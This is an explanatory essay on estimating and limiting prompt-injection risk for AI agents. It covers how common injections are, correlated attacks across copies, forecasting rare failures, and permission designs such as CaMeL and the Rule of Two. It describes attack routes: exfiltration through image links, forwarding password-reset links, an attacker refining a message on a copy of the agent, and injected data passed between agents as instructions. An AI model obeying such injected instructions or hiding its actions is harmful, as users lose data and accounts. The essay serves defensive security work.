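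If the company's agents each read one random page per task, they would read about 29 of these pages a year instead of 3,650. At a success rate of 0.5%, the company would expect one compromise in seven years. Most such compromises would do little damage. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which includes pages from two other search services, the biggest group was meant to make an AI system produce garbage. Thousands more were defensive, such as instructions not to reuse personal information. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, though another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database.

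Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarise pages supplied in four formats. Smaller models followed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, while formats that preserved the page's structure cut compliance to between 0.2% and 1.1%. At 29 encounters a year, these rates work out to between one compromise every 17 years and more than two a year.

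Exposure also depends on the harness. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the data a server sends before the page itself. An agent whose harness passes on only the visible text would not receive them.

Google has scanned several monthly versions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Its staff searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction, most of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It would triple in a year at that pace, but one three-month comparison doesn't establish a trend. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase can't be used to estimate an agent's exposure.

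Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is weak evidence of organised attackers, since website owners who want to keep AI crawlers away can copy text from each other. One template in the data from Khodayari and colleagues appears on 1,018 hosts and contains only an instruction for the AI system to repeat a fixed phrase forever.

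This evidence only weakly supports any particular exposure figure. A search for known phrases misses attackers who avoid them, and the most skilled attackers have the most reason to do so. Common Crawl omits pages behind a login, and it contains no private email, the channel that matters for the email assistant. Barracuda found phishing messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but that finding does not give a rate per thousand emails. Averages over the web can also mislead, because the 9,676 pages were on just 285 hosts. Most agents would encounter none of them, while an agent that worked with one of those sites every day could encounter many.

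A company can learn more about its own exposure by searching its past mail for injections and reading a random sample of messages by hand. Even if the sample contains no injections, the same 3/n rule gives an upper limit. If 3,000 randomly chosen emails contain none, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. An inbox that receives 10,000 emails a day could still get up to ten attacks a day.

### One attack against every copy

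The expected number of compromises doesn't show whether they will happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose 10,000 offices use identical copies of the email assistant, and an attacker sends the same message to all of them. If each copy had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying, about 50 offices would be compromised. But the copies share a model and a harness, so a message that works on one tends to work on the others. In the extreme case, one message in 200 works on every copy and the rest work on none. The average is still 50 compromises per mailing, but after 200 different mailings there is a 63% chance that at least one has compromised all 10,000 offices.

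The average underestimates the number of compromises when the attacker can choose which message to send. An attacker with a copy of the assistant can test messages until one works, which takes about 200 tries at a rate of 0.5%, and then send only that one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. If the message worked as often in other people's inboxes, it would compromise about 5,000 offices, a hundred times the average. The 0.5% would then indicate how many tries the attacker needed, and would greatly understate the risk to each victim.

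Anthropic likewise says that a single malicious instruction on a public webpage or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose the victims. The attack may also compromise agents built on other models, to the extent that it transfers.

Real copies differ more than those in the extreme case. Users ask for different things, inboxes hold different mail, and a model may respond differently to the same text. But the attacks found on the web are already repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted theirs into 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of cases. An agent that obeys one of the common templates will probably obey it on many of the pages where it appears.

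An expected 18 compromises a year could therefore mean one every three weeks, or none for nine years and then 180 in one morning. For an agent with many copies, a deployer should estimate the size of the worst single event as well as the yearly average. A reasonable starting point is the number of copies that could read the same content before anyone noticed.

### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

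No company will run millions of trials to find a one-in-a-million failure, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast such failures from small tests. The methods make different assumptions and estimate different quantities.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest probability of harmful output to expect among many more prompts than they tested. Because a prompt that fails once may succeed if repeated, they measure the probability that each tested prompt produces the harmful output, even when that probability is tiny. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and look only at the ten highest scores. Among such extreme values, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises, so they extend that line to make the estimate.

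The researchers tested this method on attempts to obtain instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt among 90,000 would be, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since for a forecast of 18 compromises a year it would cover a range from about 2 to 180.

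Feng and colleagues forecast the effect of more attempts rather than more prompts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. With enough attempts, the share of requests that nobody has yet broken then shrinks in a regular way:

share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many very hard requests there are, and the researchers estimate it from the number of successes on each request. With 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. The baseline method was wrong by 12.04 points. By either figure, their predictions are much more accurate than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, but the task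 is also easier, because the requests stay the same and only the number of attempts grows tenfold.

The forecast for Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A curve of this form drawn through the results at ten and a hundred attempts gives about 79% at 1,000 attempts. The simpler mix, in which 37% of the scenarios can't be broken, stays at 63% however many more attempts are made. The three published percentages aren't enough to tell which forecast is better. That would require the number of successes in each scenario, which developers rarely publish.

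Schaeffer and colleagues also use the spread of success rates across requests to forecast how fast the average success rate rises with more attempts. On artificial data, where they knew the true answer, their estimate had about a tenth of the error of the usual curve-fitting method. This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but weaker evidence about a deployed agent, because its attackers do not follow an artificial distribution.

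Another method breaks a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often prompts make a model produce extremely long answers, which waste computing resources. They start with random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, and generate variations whose answers are at least as long. Then they repeat the process with a higher cutoff. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first cutoff, a tenth of the variations pass the second, and half of the next set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probability applies to artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that it does not estimate how common the behaviour would be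 in deployment.

None of these experiments forecasts successful injections against a working agent. Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt is independent, and Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. An attacker who learns from each failure violates the assumptions of both papers. The forecasts are therefore more useful against mass mailings, where the attacks change slowly, than against an attacker who has chosen a particular target. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, where the prompts are real and a rising maximum could give a warning before the first failure.

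## How an agent's permissions limit the damage

All of these forecasts start from a measured attack success rate, but a stronger attacker can succeed more often. A deployer can also assume that an attacker fully controls everything the model writes, then work out the worst that the agent's tools and credentials would allow. Even a high attack success rate may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a misleading summary, while a very low rate may not be low enough if the attacker could empty a bank account.

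### The worst-case permissions test

The deployer can do the test from the written baseline alone, without attacking the agent. She lists every tool the model can call and every credential the agent can reach, including keys in files it can open. She notes the most harmful use each one permits. She then looks for harmful combinations, such as searching the inbox for a password and emailing it out, and marks the results that nobody could undo.

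The list should cover everything a credential permits, even if the developer meant the agent to do less with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction, warning that a valid credential may give access to a system without settling which actions are authorised. An agent that can run code and read a stored mail key can do everything the key allows, whatever tools its developer gave it.

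Here is the test for the email assistant, for the same assistant without outbound mail, and for an agent that browses the web without logging in anywhere:

| Configuration | What the attacker gains | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that can send to any address | All of the user's mail, and her name as a sender | The whole inbox leaks; the attacker takes over her other accounts; colleagues get false payment requests from her address |
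| Same assistant, no outbound mail | All of her mail as input, but only her screen as output | A false summary, a hidden deadline or a malicious link; a leak if the screen loads outside images |
| Browsing agent with no login | The public web and the text of her request | False research results; a leak of whatever she typed; abusive forms sent to other people's websites |

The account takeover needs only one forwarded message. The attacker asks another service to reset the user's password, the service emails the user a reset link, and the assistant forwards the link to the attacker.

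An agent can still leak data after its send tool is removed. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that it can do so by loading an image or offering a link to click. A hijacked assistant could add to its summary an image whose web address ends with the text of a private message. When the mail program fetches the image, the attacker's server records the address, including the message. Displaying summaries as plain text, without images or active links, stops this. The Frontier Model Forum describes another fix, software that stops an agent from automatically fetching any address that is not already publicly indexed. An address containing stolen text would not be indexed, so the agent could not fetch it automatically.

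The browsing agent's short list also depends on where it runs. On an office network, it may be able to open internal pages that don't require a password, and those pages then belong on the list.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two published rules shorten this test to three questions. Willison's lethal trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three can make it fetch the data and send it to him. The email assistant has all three. Users can also combine them by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, and a single tool can provide all three. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

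Meta's version covers more kinds of harm. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

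Every agent with the trifecta also breaks the Rule of Two, but some agents break the Rule of Two without having the trifecta. Suppose a support agent reads customer messages and can delete company records, but cannot send anything outside the company. It lacks the trifecta because it cannot leak the records. It still has all three properties in Meta's rule, and a hostile customer could trick it into deleting the records. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's broader rule because the trifecta covers only data theft.

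He then argued that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark every pair of properties as safe, because an agent that combines untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the deployer must still judge correctly which systems matter. The gym's booking system, for example, may have looked harmless before an assistant removed someone from its waiting list.

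Neither rule covers harm done through the agent's answer. An assistant that can only read mail satisfies both, but it could still put a false bank account number in its summary. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in a response from its rule, along with agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges.

Memory can also defeat a rule that applies to each session separately. If an agent reads hostile mail today and keeps a note of it, the injection can return tomorrow in a session that was supposed to contain only trusted input. The hypothetical email assistant keeps no memory between sessions, so it does not have this problem.

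Willison reports a stricter principle from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025): untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Under this principle, an agent can have all three properties, provided something other than the model prevents the input from triggering such actions.

### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

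CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is the best-known attempt to do that. It builds on an earlier design of Willison's with two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads the content and has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a user who asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

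1. The privileged model sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the last email, extracts an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, in a format that the program has fixed in advance. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the email it came from.
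4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is not on the list, it can ask the user or refuse.

A hidden command to forward the whole inbox fails because the program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the model that reads the command cannot add one. The attacker can still try to substitute their own address for Bob's. Willison's original design did not protect against this, so CaMeL adds the tags and policies.

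Since none of this relies on recognising an attack, a newly invented wording fares no better than an old one.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests also found it secure, but with a much larger loss of task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the full AgentDojo suite, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59.

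Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's policies off and then on, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the attack figures count only those that did.

| Model | Policies | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
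| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Most of the protection in this test came from writing the plan first. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and account number come from an untrusted source, so a strict policy blocks the payment.

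AgentDojo may understate how much the policies help, because its attacks are fixed and nobody wrote them to exploit a CaMeL plan. An attacker who knew that the policies were off would concentrate on changing addresses and account numbers, so the policies are the most important part of the defense for an agent that makes payments.

The makers of rival systems ran both of these tests, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to fit its test, so CaMeL may have performed worse than it would have in its designers' hands. Still, enforcing such policies does reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues cite a third team, using a different design, whose system went from completing 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat suite to completing 8 when it enforced similar policies. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

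CaMeL lowers task success less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Almost all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, although these were also fixed attacks.

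### What gets past CaMeL

CaMeL protects the sequence of actions and, when its policies are on, the flow of data into them, but it does not ensure that the data is true. If a hostile email causes the quarantined model to write a false summary, the interpreter will deliver that summary as planned.

A user can also hand over control by telling the agent to follow instructions that an attacker can change. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to make a payment as a text file instructs, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The agent that Garby and colleagues built, which also tracks where data comes from, was attacked in 1,296 runs and resisted in all but two, both on this task. They note that the original CaMeL evaluation had the same failure, which CaMeL's designers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop. A rule based on where data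 comes from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if both arrive in the same file.

An agent that operates a screen is harder to protect, because it normally has to look at the screen before it can choose the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if there is one. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could not add a step, but a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could make the agent follow a planned branch to a malicious site. Policies are little help here, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

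The guarantee also breaks when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated this text as data. The coordinating agent then put its summary inside a request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and emailed the data to the outside address. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such hierarchy where at least one tool returns untrusted content. When they sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, none of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but task success on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

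A fixed limit depends on the code that enforces it, so mistakes in the interpreter are a further risk. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss a secret that a program reveals by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a program changes a setting when the user's balance is low and sends an email if the setting has not changed. The email reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL tags a variable only on a branch that runs, so the unchanged setting carries no tag.

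### Limits that hold and measures that lower the odds

CaMeL is one of several controls that keep working after an attacker has taken over the model. Others are older and simpler. They differ from classifiers and training in what has to go wrong before they fail:

| Measure | Does it hold if the attacker controls the model's output? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a tool | Yes | Another tool does the same thing |
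| Credential limited to certain data or actions | Yes | Someone grants more than the task needs |
| Network rule that allows only listed destinations | Yes | A listed destination can pass data on |
| Sandbox that isolates the agent's files and programs | Yes | Bugs, or secrets left inside it |
| Classifier on inputs or tool calls | No, it only lowers the odds | An attack that it does not recognise |
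| Training the model to resist injections | No, it only lowers the odds | An attack that still persuades the model |

Even a reliably enforced limit helps only if it covers the harm in question. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a sandbox that permits outgoing mail. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible email while the sandbox works exactly as configured. For the email assistant, a list of approved recipients protects against this leak better than isolating the machine it runs on.

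Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%. In August 2026 he discussed a case in which the classifier in Claude's auto mode allowed a process that turned out to be malware, then blocked the command meant to stop it. Nobody had tricked the model with hidden instructions in the usual sense, but the case shows that a classifier can allow a harmful action and block a legitimate one in the same incident. He endorses advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access, monitor them, and make sure they can't access passwords and keys.

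Classifiers and training are still useful. They have greatly reduced the attack success rate in some developers' tests, and they are the main protection against harms that no permission can exclude, such as a false summary. But they don't affect the result of the worst-case test, which starts from the assumption that the attack has already passed them.

### What a user's approval is worth

A confirmation box combines both kinds of protection. Software can guarantee that the assistant stops before it sends a message, but only the user can catch a wrong message. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, admits that its system burdens users and that user fatigue is a problem, meaning that people who face constant requests for approval start to agree to everything. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Meta names blind confirmation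 as one way a design can follow the Rule of Two and still fail.

These warnings come from experienced people, but none of the three measures how often tired users approve a harmful action, so a deployer has no good figure to put into a calculation. Even without one, the arithmetic is discouraging, because a user who confirms 40 outgoing messages every working day confirms about 10,000 a year, and perhaps one of them is hostile.

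Some developers now ask users to approve fewer of an agent's actions. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions, the default for several subscription plans in its coding tool Claude Code. A classifier does not become less careful after many requests, as a user might, but like user approval it only makes a harmful action less likely and does not rule it out.

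Asking the user to approve an agent's actions is most useful when the requests are rare and ordinary software, rather than the model, writes them. If the model writes them, an attacker who controls its output could describe a forwarded inbox as a meeting reminder. A request that appears only for new recipients and shows the real address and attachments lets the user check what is being sent and to whom. Safeguards like this also need to activate when they should. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in 2025, it promised a "watch mode" that would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Simon Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, and it did not seem to start on either.

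### What this means for readiness

Suppose two firms build assistants on the same model, and the model is poor at resisting injections. The first assistant reads one mailbox of public enquiries, holds no other data, and writes plain-text drafts for staff to check. The second has all the permissions in the table at the start of this section. The first may be ready to deploy as it stands, because a successful attack produces only a bad draft. The second is not ready, even though the attack success rate is the same.

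If the second firm decides that its assistant would be acceptable with a list of approved recipients, it has approved a new baseline, and the original is still unacceptable. The firm should also check that the assistant can still do its job, because if the list blocks half of the staff's normal mail, the firm will drop it within a week.

When a limit is already in the baseline, the deployer should confirm that it works. This takes far fewer attempts than measuring an attack success rate. An engineer can bypass the model and make the forbidden call directly, for example by calling the send tool with an unlisted address. If the software blocks the call, it will do so however an injection is worded. The engineer then has to test the other ways to send data out, such as calendar invitations, shared documents and image links, because a limit on one doesn't restrict the others.

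### Do useful agents need all three capabilities?

The usual objection to these rules is that they forbid the agents people want. For example, an email assistant has to read messages from strangers, access the user's private information, and send replies. Meta acknowledges that some uses people want will not fit the Rule of Two, such as background processes where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that narrowing an agent's scope may make it less useful.

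Many tasks need only some of an agent's permissions. The assistant can write a morning summary without the send tool, then get the tool back in a fresh session when the user asks it to send a particular message. Meta also describes an agent that researches on the open web, then irreversibly loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An injection from the web could still distort the agent's work, but could not make it send anything out.

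Designers can also narrow a capability instead of removing it. For an email bot, Meta suggests limiting either the senders it reads or the recipients it writes to, with a person checking any other draft. Limiting the recipients suits the email assistant better, because a trusted sender's account can be hijacked and most offices have to read mail from strangers. CaMeL keeps all three capabilities but makes some tasks impossible to complete.

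The objection still holds for some agents. A sales assistant that answers new customers overnight, using the firm's private price list, has to write to strangers about confidential matters unsupervised. Limiting its credential to the price list would protect the rest of the firm's data, but not the prices. The worst case for such an agent remains serious even with every practical limit in place, so the decision to deploy it depends on how often attacks succeed.

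## Which rates rule out deployment

If an agent could still do serious harm, its deployer has to decide what attack success rate is too high. The main European texts and the leading private standard for agents don't set a limit.

### No official maximum

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as some that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems need an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the page gives no figure for any of them. Developers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the paragraph that requires this does not mention resistance to attack. The Commission still has to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, according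 to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 15*. An ordinary email assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard for AI systems in general, requires organisations to test a system before deploying it and recommends using independent testers. It sets no pass rate. Organisations choose their controls by weighing cost against their own tolerance for risk, and ETSI warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls in place.

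The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a private certification scheme for agents, AIUC-1, whose requirements set no maximum attack success rate. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, a certified company needs a programme of adversarial testing, and outside experts must test its agent's tool calls at least every three months. In an example about unauthorised refunds, the tester records the acceptance criteria and the results, and the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC sells certification but warns that a certificate does not guarantee safety.

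Security testers can also use OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a community catalogue of testable requirements. OWASP leaves risk assessment methods to other frameworks, so the catalogue helps testers check protections but not decide how much risk to accept. In the United States, CAISI was still asking in 2026 how to assess an agent's security.

Some published schemes use numbers. Cisco, which sells network and security products, proposes holding back a new model if certain kinds of attack succeed more often than before, with a threshold of 3 percentage points. Cisco based the threshold on the uncertainty in its measurements, not on the harm an attack could do. A model whose attack success rate rose from 40% to 42% would pass. The benchmark consortium MLCommons sorts models into five grades for resistance to jailbreaks, but a chatbot's grade is not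 enough to decide whether an agent should be allowed to read someone's email.

VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the industry had no standard even for measuring prompt injection. It advised buyers to run their own tests, set a pass threshold, and deploy nothing that fails to meet it. The advice is sensible but leaves open how to choose the threshold.

### Calculating a ceiling

A deployer can calculate a threshold from the harm she is willing to tolerate. She needs to estimate how many attacks the agent will meet and what share of the successful ones will cause the harm in question:

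highest acceptable rate = tolerated compromises per year ÷ (attacks per year × share of successes that cause the harm)

Take the company whose agents meet 3,650 attacks a year. Suppose it would tolerate one serious leak per decade, or 0.1 a year, and every successful attack causes one. The ceiling is 0.1 ÷ 3,650, which is about 0.003%, or one success in 36,500 attacks. The other rows change the harm or one of the estimates:

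| Harm | Tolerated | Attacks per year | Successes that cause the harm | Ceiling | Clean independent trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential mail | One in ten years | 3,650 | All | 0.0027% | 109,000 |
| Same leak, harder to cause | One in ten years | 3,650 | One in ten | 0.027% | 11,000 |
| Same leak, small office | One in ten years | 36.5 | All | 0.27% | 1,100 |
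| Bad draft that staff correct | One a week | 3,650 | All | 1.4% | 210 |

The last column uses the 3/n rule for clean results. A rate of 1% can be acceptable for one agent and far too high for another. At 1%, an assistant that only drafts replies to public enquiries would produce about 37 bad drafts a year, and staff who read every draft could correct them. An assistant that can send mail would cause about 37 leaks a year at the same rate.

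No published test comes close to meeting the requirement in the first row. OpenAI's largest test of dots without a successful attack used 16,600 attack emails, about 15% of the number needed, even if every email counted as an independent trial. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% for indirect attacks is about 77 times the maximum allowed in that row.

Ruling an agent out takes far less testing than approving one. If an agent's true leak rate were exactly at the ceiling of 0.0027%, a test of 2,000 independent attempts would produce two or more leaks less than 0.2% of the time, so two leaks are strong evidence that the agent is over the ceiling. The hypothetical test of the email assistant found 14 leaks in 2,000 attempts, so this company should not deploy it as it stands.

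The leak rate would be too high even if those testers were more skilled than most real attackers. If only 1% of the company's attacks came from skilled people and the rest always failed, the company would still face about 36 skilled attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.7%, those would cause about one leak every four years, more than twice the rate the company tolerates.

The tolerated figure also needs careful wording, because a board that hears "one leak in ten years" may think it has approved something much safer than it has. An average of one leak per decade still means a 63% chance of at least one leak within ten years. If the board wants no more than a 5% chance of any leak in that time, the ceiling falls to about 0.00014%, and a tester would need about 2.1 million trials without a leak to show that the agent meets it.

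Because the number of attacks is very uncertain, the deployer should calculate the ceiling for both the most likely number and the highest plausible one. If the agent passes at the most likely number but fails at the highest, she can narrow her estimate or restrict the agent so that fewer successful attacks cause harm.

### When one working attack is enough

Some people argue that a single reproducible attack should rule out deployment if the harm is grave or irreversible, however low the overall rate of successful attacks. An attack is reproducible if it works again when the tester repeats it from the same starting point.

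The case for this rule is that an average rate is misleading once someone finds a working attack, because the attacker can reuse the same message against every copy of the agent. Security teams already apply this reasoning to ordinary software. They would fix a known flaw that lets strangers read private mail even if only one input in 10,000 triggered it.

If applied strictly, the rule would exclude most agents with dangerous permissions, since strong adaptive testers have usually found at least one attack that works. It also gives companies a reason to test badly, because weak testing is less likely to find an attack that would rule out deployment. Requiring independent testers with a fixed minimum budget would largely remove that incentive. Excluding most of these agents seems justified when the alternative is irreversible harm, and the deployer can still reduce an agent's permissions and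 try again.

The rule is too strict for small harms. If an attack can only make the assistant write an odd draft, a company has reason to fix the assistant but could reasonably keep using it in the meantime.

### Weighing the expected loss

A finance director might prefer to compare costs and benefits. Suppose the 18 compromises a year in the starting case cost $500 each to clean up, while the agents save $200,000 a year in staff time. The expected loss is $9,000 a year, so refusing to deploy the agents would give up a net saving of $191,000. Companies accept some card fraud and shoplifting for the same reason. The ETSI standard does not rule out this approach, since it lets organisations consider the cost of controls.

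This calculation works well for frequent, small and independent losses, but agent failures may not fit that pattern. If the company has underestimated its exposure by a factor of a hundred, the expected loss is $900,000 and the agents lose money. A firm that could pay for 18 separate incidents may not survive 180 in one morning, so the calculation should include the largest single event.

A successful attack may also lead to more attacks, because anyone can copy an injection that earns money. A company that bases its estimate on last year's attacks could therefore underestimate both how many attacks it will face and how often they will succeed.

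A company's estimate of its losses may also leave out harm to other people. When an email assistant leaks a customer's medical letter, the company may count $500 for the clean-up, while the customer bears most of the harm and gets none of the $200,000. Including the customer's harm in the total is fairer, but that harm is hard to measure in dollars, and the customer has not agreed to the exchange. Expected loss is probably the best guide for losses that fall on the company itself and that it can recover from.

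### Comparing the agent with a person

Human assistants also fall for tricks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and predicted that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI wants people to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

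Comparing an agent with a human employee is reasonable. No employer asks a new secretary to prove that fewer than one phishing email in 36,500 will deceive her. If an agent resists more attacks than the person who would otherwise do the work, rejecting it for exceeding a limit that no employee could meet leaves the company less secure.

The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams on people, because people can learn to recognise deception, whereas only OpenAI can find a technical fix for injection. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The point about training is weaker than the one about responsibility, since developers also train models against attacks and one update can protect every copy. But users cannot retrain the agents they depend on, so the objection about responsibility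 holds.

An average can also hide differences in how people and agents fail. An attacker can practise on a copy of the agent thousands of times, which isn't possible with a secretary, and a message that deceives one secretary may not deceive the next. A secretary who gets an email asking her to forward the whole inbox may also find it strange and mention it to a colleague. An agent might forward the inbox in seconds and then write a summary that doesn't mention it.

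A fair comparison would give the agent and the staff the same tasks and the same hostile messages, then measure how many of the attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. OpenAI's post gives no such figures for people or for Atlas, so the comparison remains an argument in principle. The agent may also replace a program instead of a person. An ordinary mail filter that sorts messages by sender can make mistakes, but the wording of an email can't make it forward the inbox.

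### Trusting only the permissions

The most sceptical position is that no measured rate can justify deployment. A 99.9% success rate is less reassuring for an agent under attack than for a bridge in storms, because attackers deliberately look for the remaining 0.1% and for failures that the test missed. An attacker with a stronger model may also succeed where the tester failed, as happened in the tests of Gemini 4 Argon. On this view, any rate can turn out to be wrong, so only limits that hold after a successful attack deserve trust, such as those required by the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two.

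OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult, but replies that better defences still make attacks harder and more expensive. That helps a deployer who expects mostly copied injections much more than it helps a bank.

Permissions alone don't provide enough protection either. They don't prevent a false summary, and the overnight sales assistant needs access to confidential prices while it writes to strangers. A deployer who ignored rates would have to treat a model that fails half the time the same as one that fails once in a thousand attempts if both had the same permissions. The sceptics are right that a low rate should never be the only protection against a disaster. But for harms that the deployer can tolerate and reverse, a rate from a good adaptive test is useful evidence, even if it is somewhat inaccurate.

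### What developers did

Developers have released browser agents despite known weaknesses. In late 2025, Anthropic moved its Chrome extension from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers. In its internal tests, 1.4% of attacks still succeeded against the safest configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The rates for three other Claude models with the same safeguards were 1.9% to 2.4%. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk" and wrote that no browser agent is immune.

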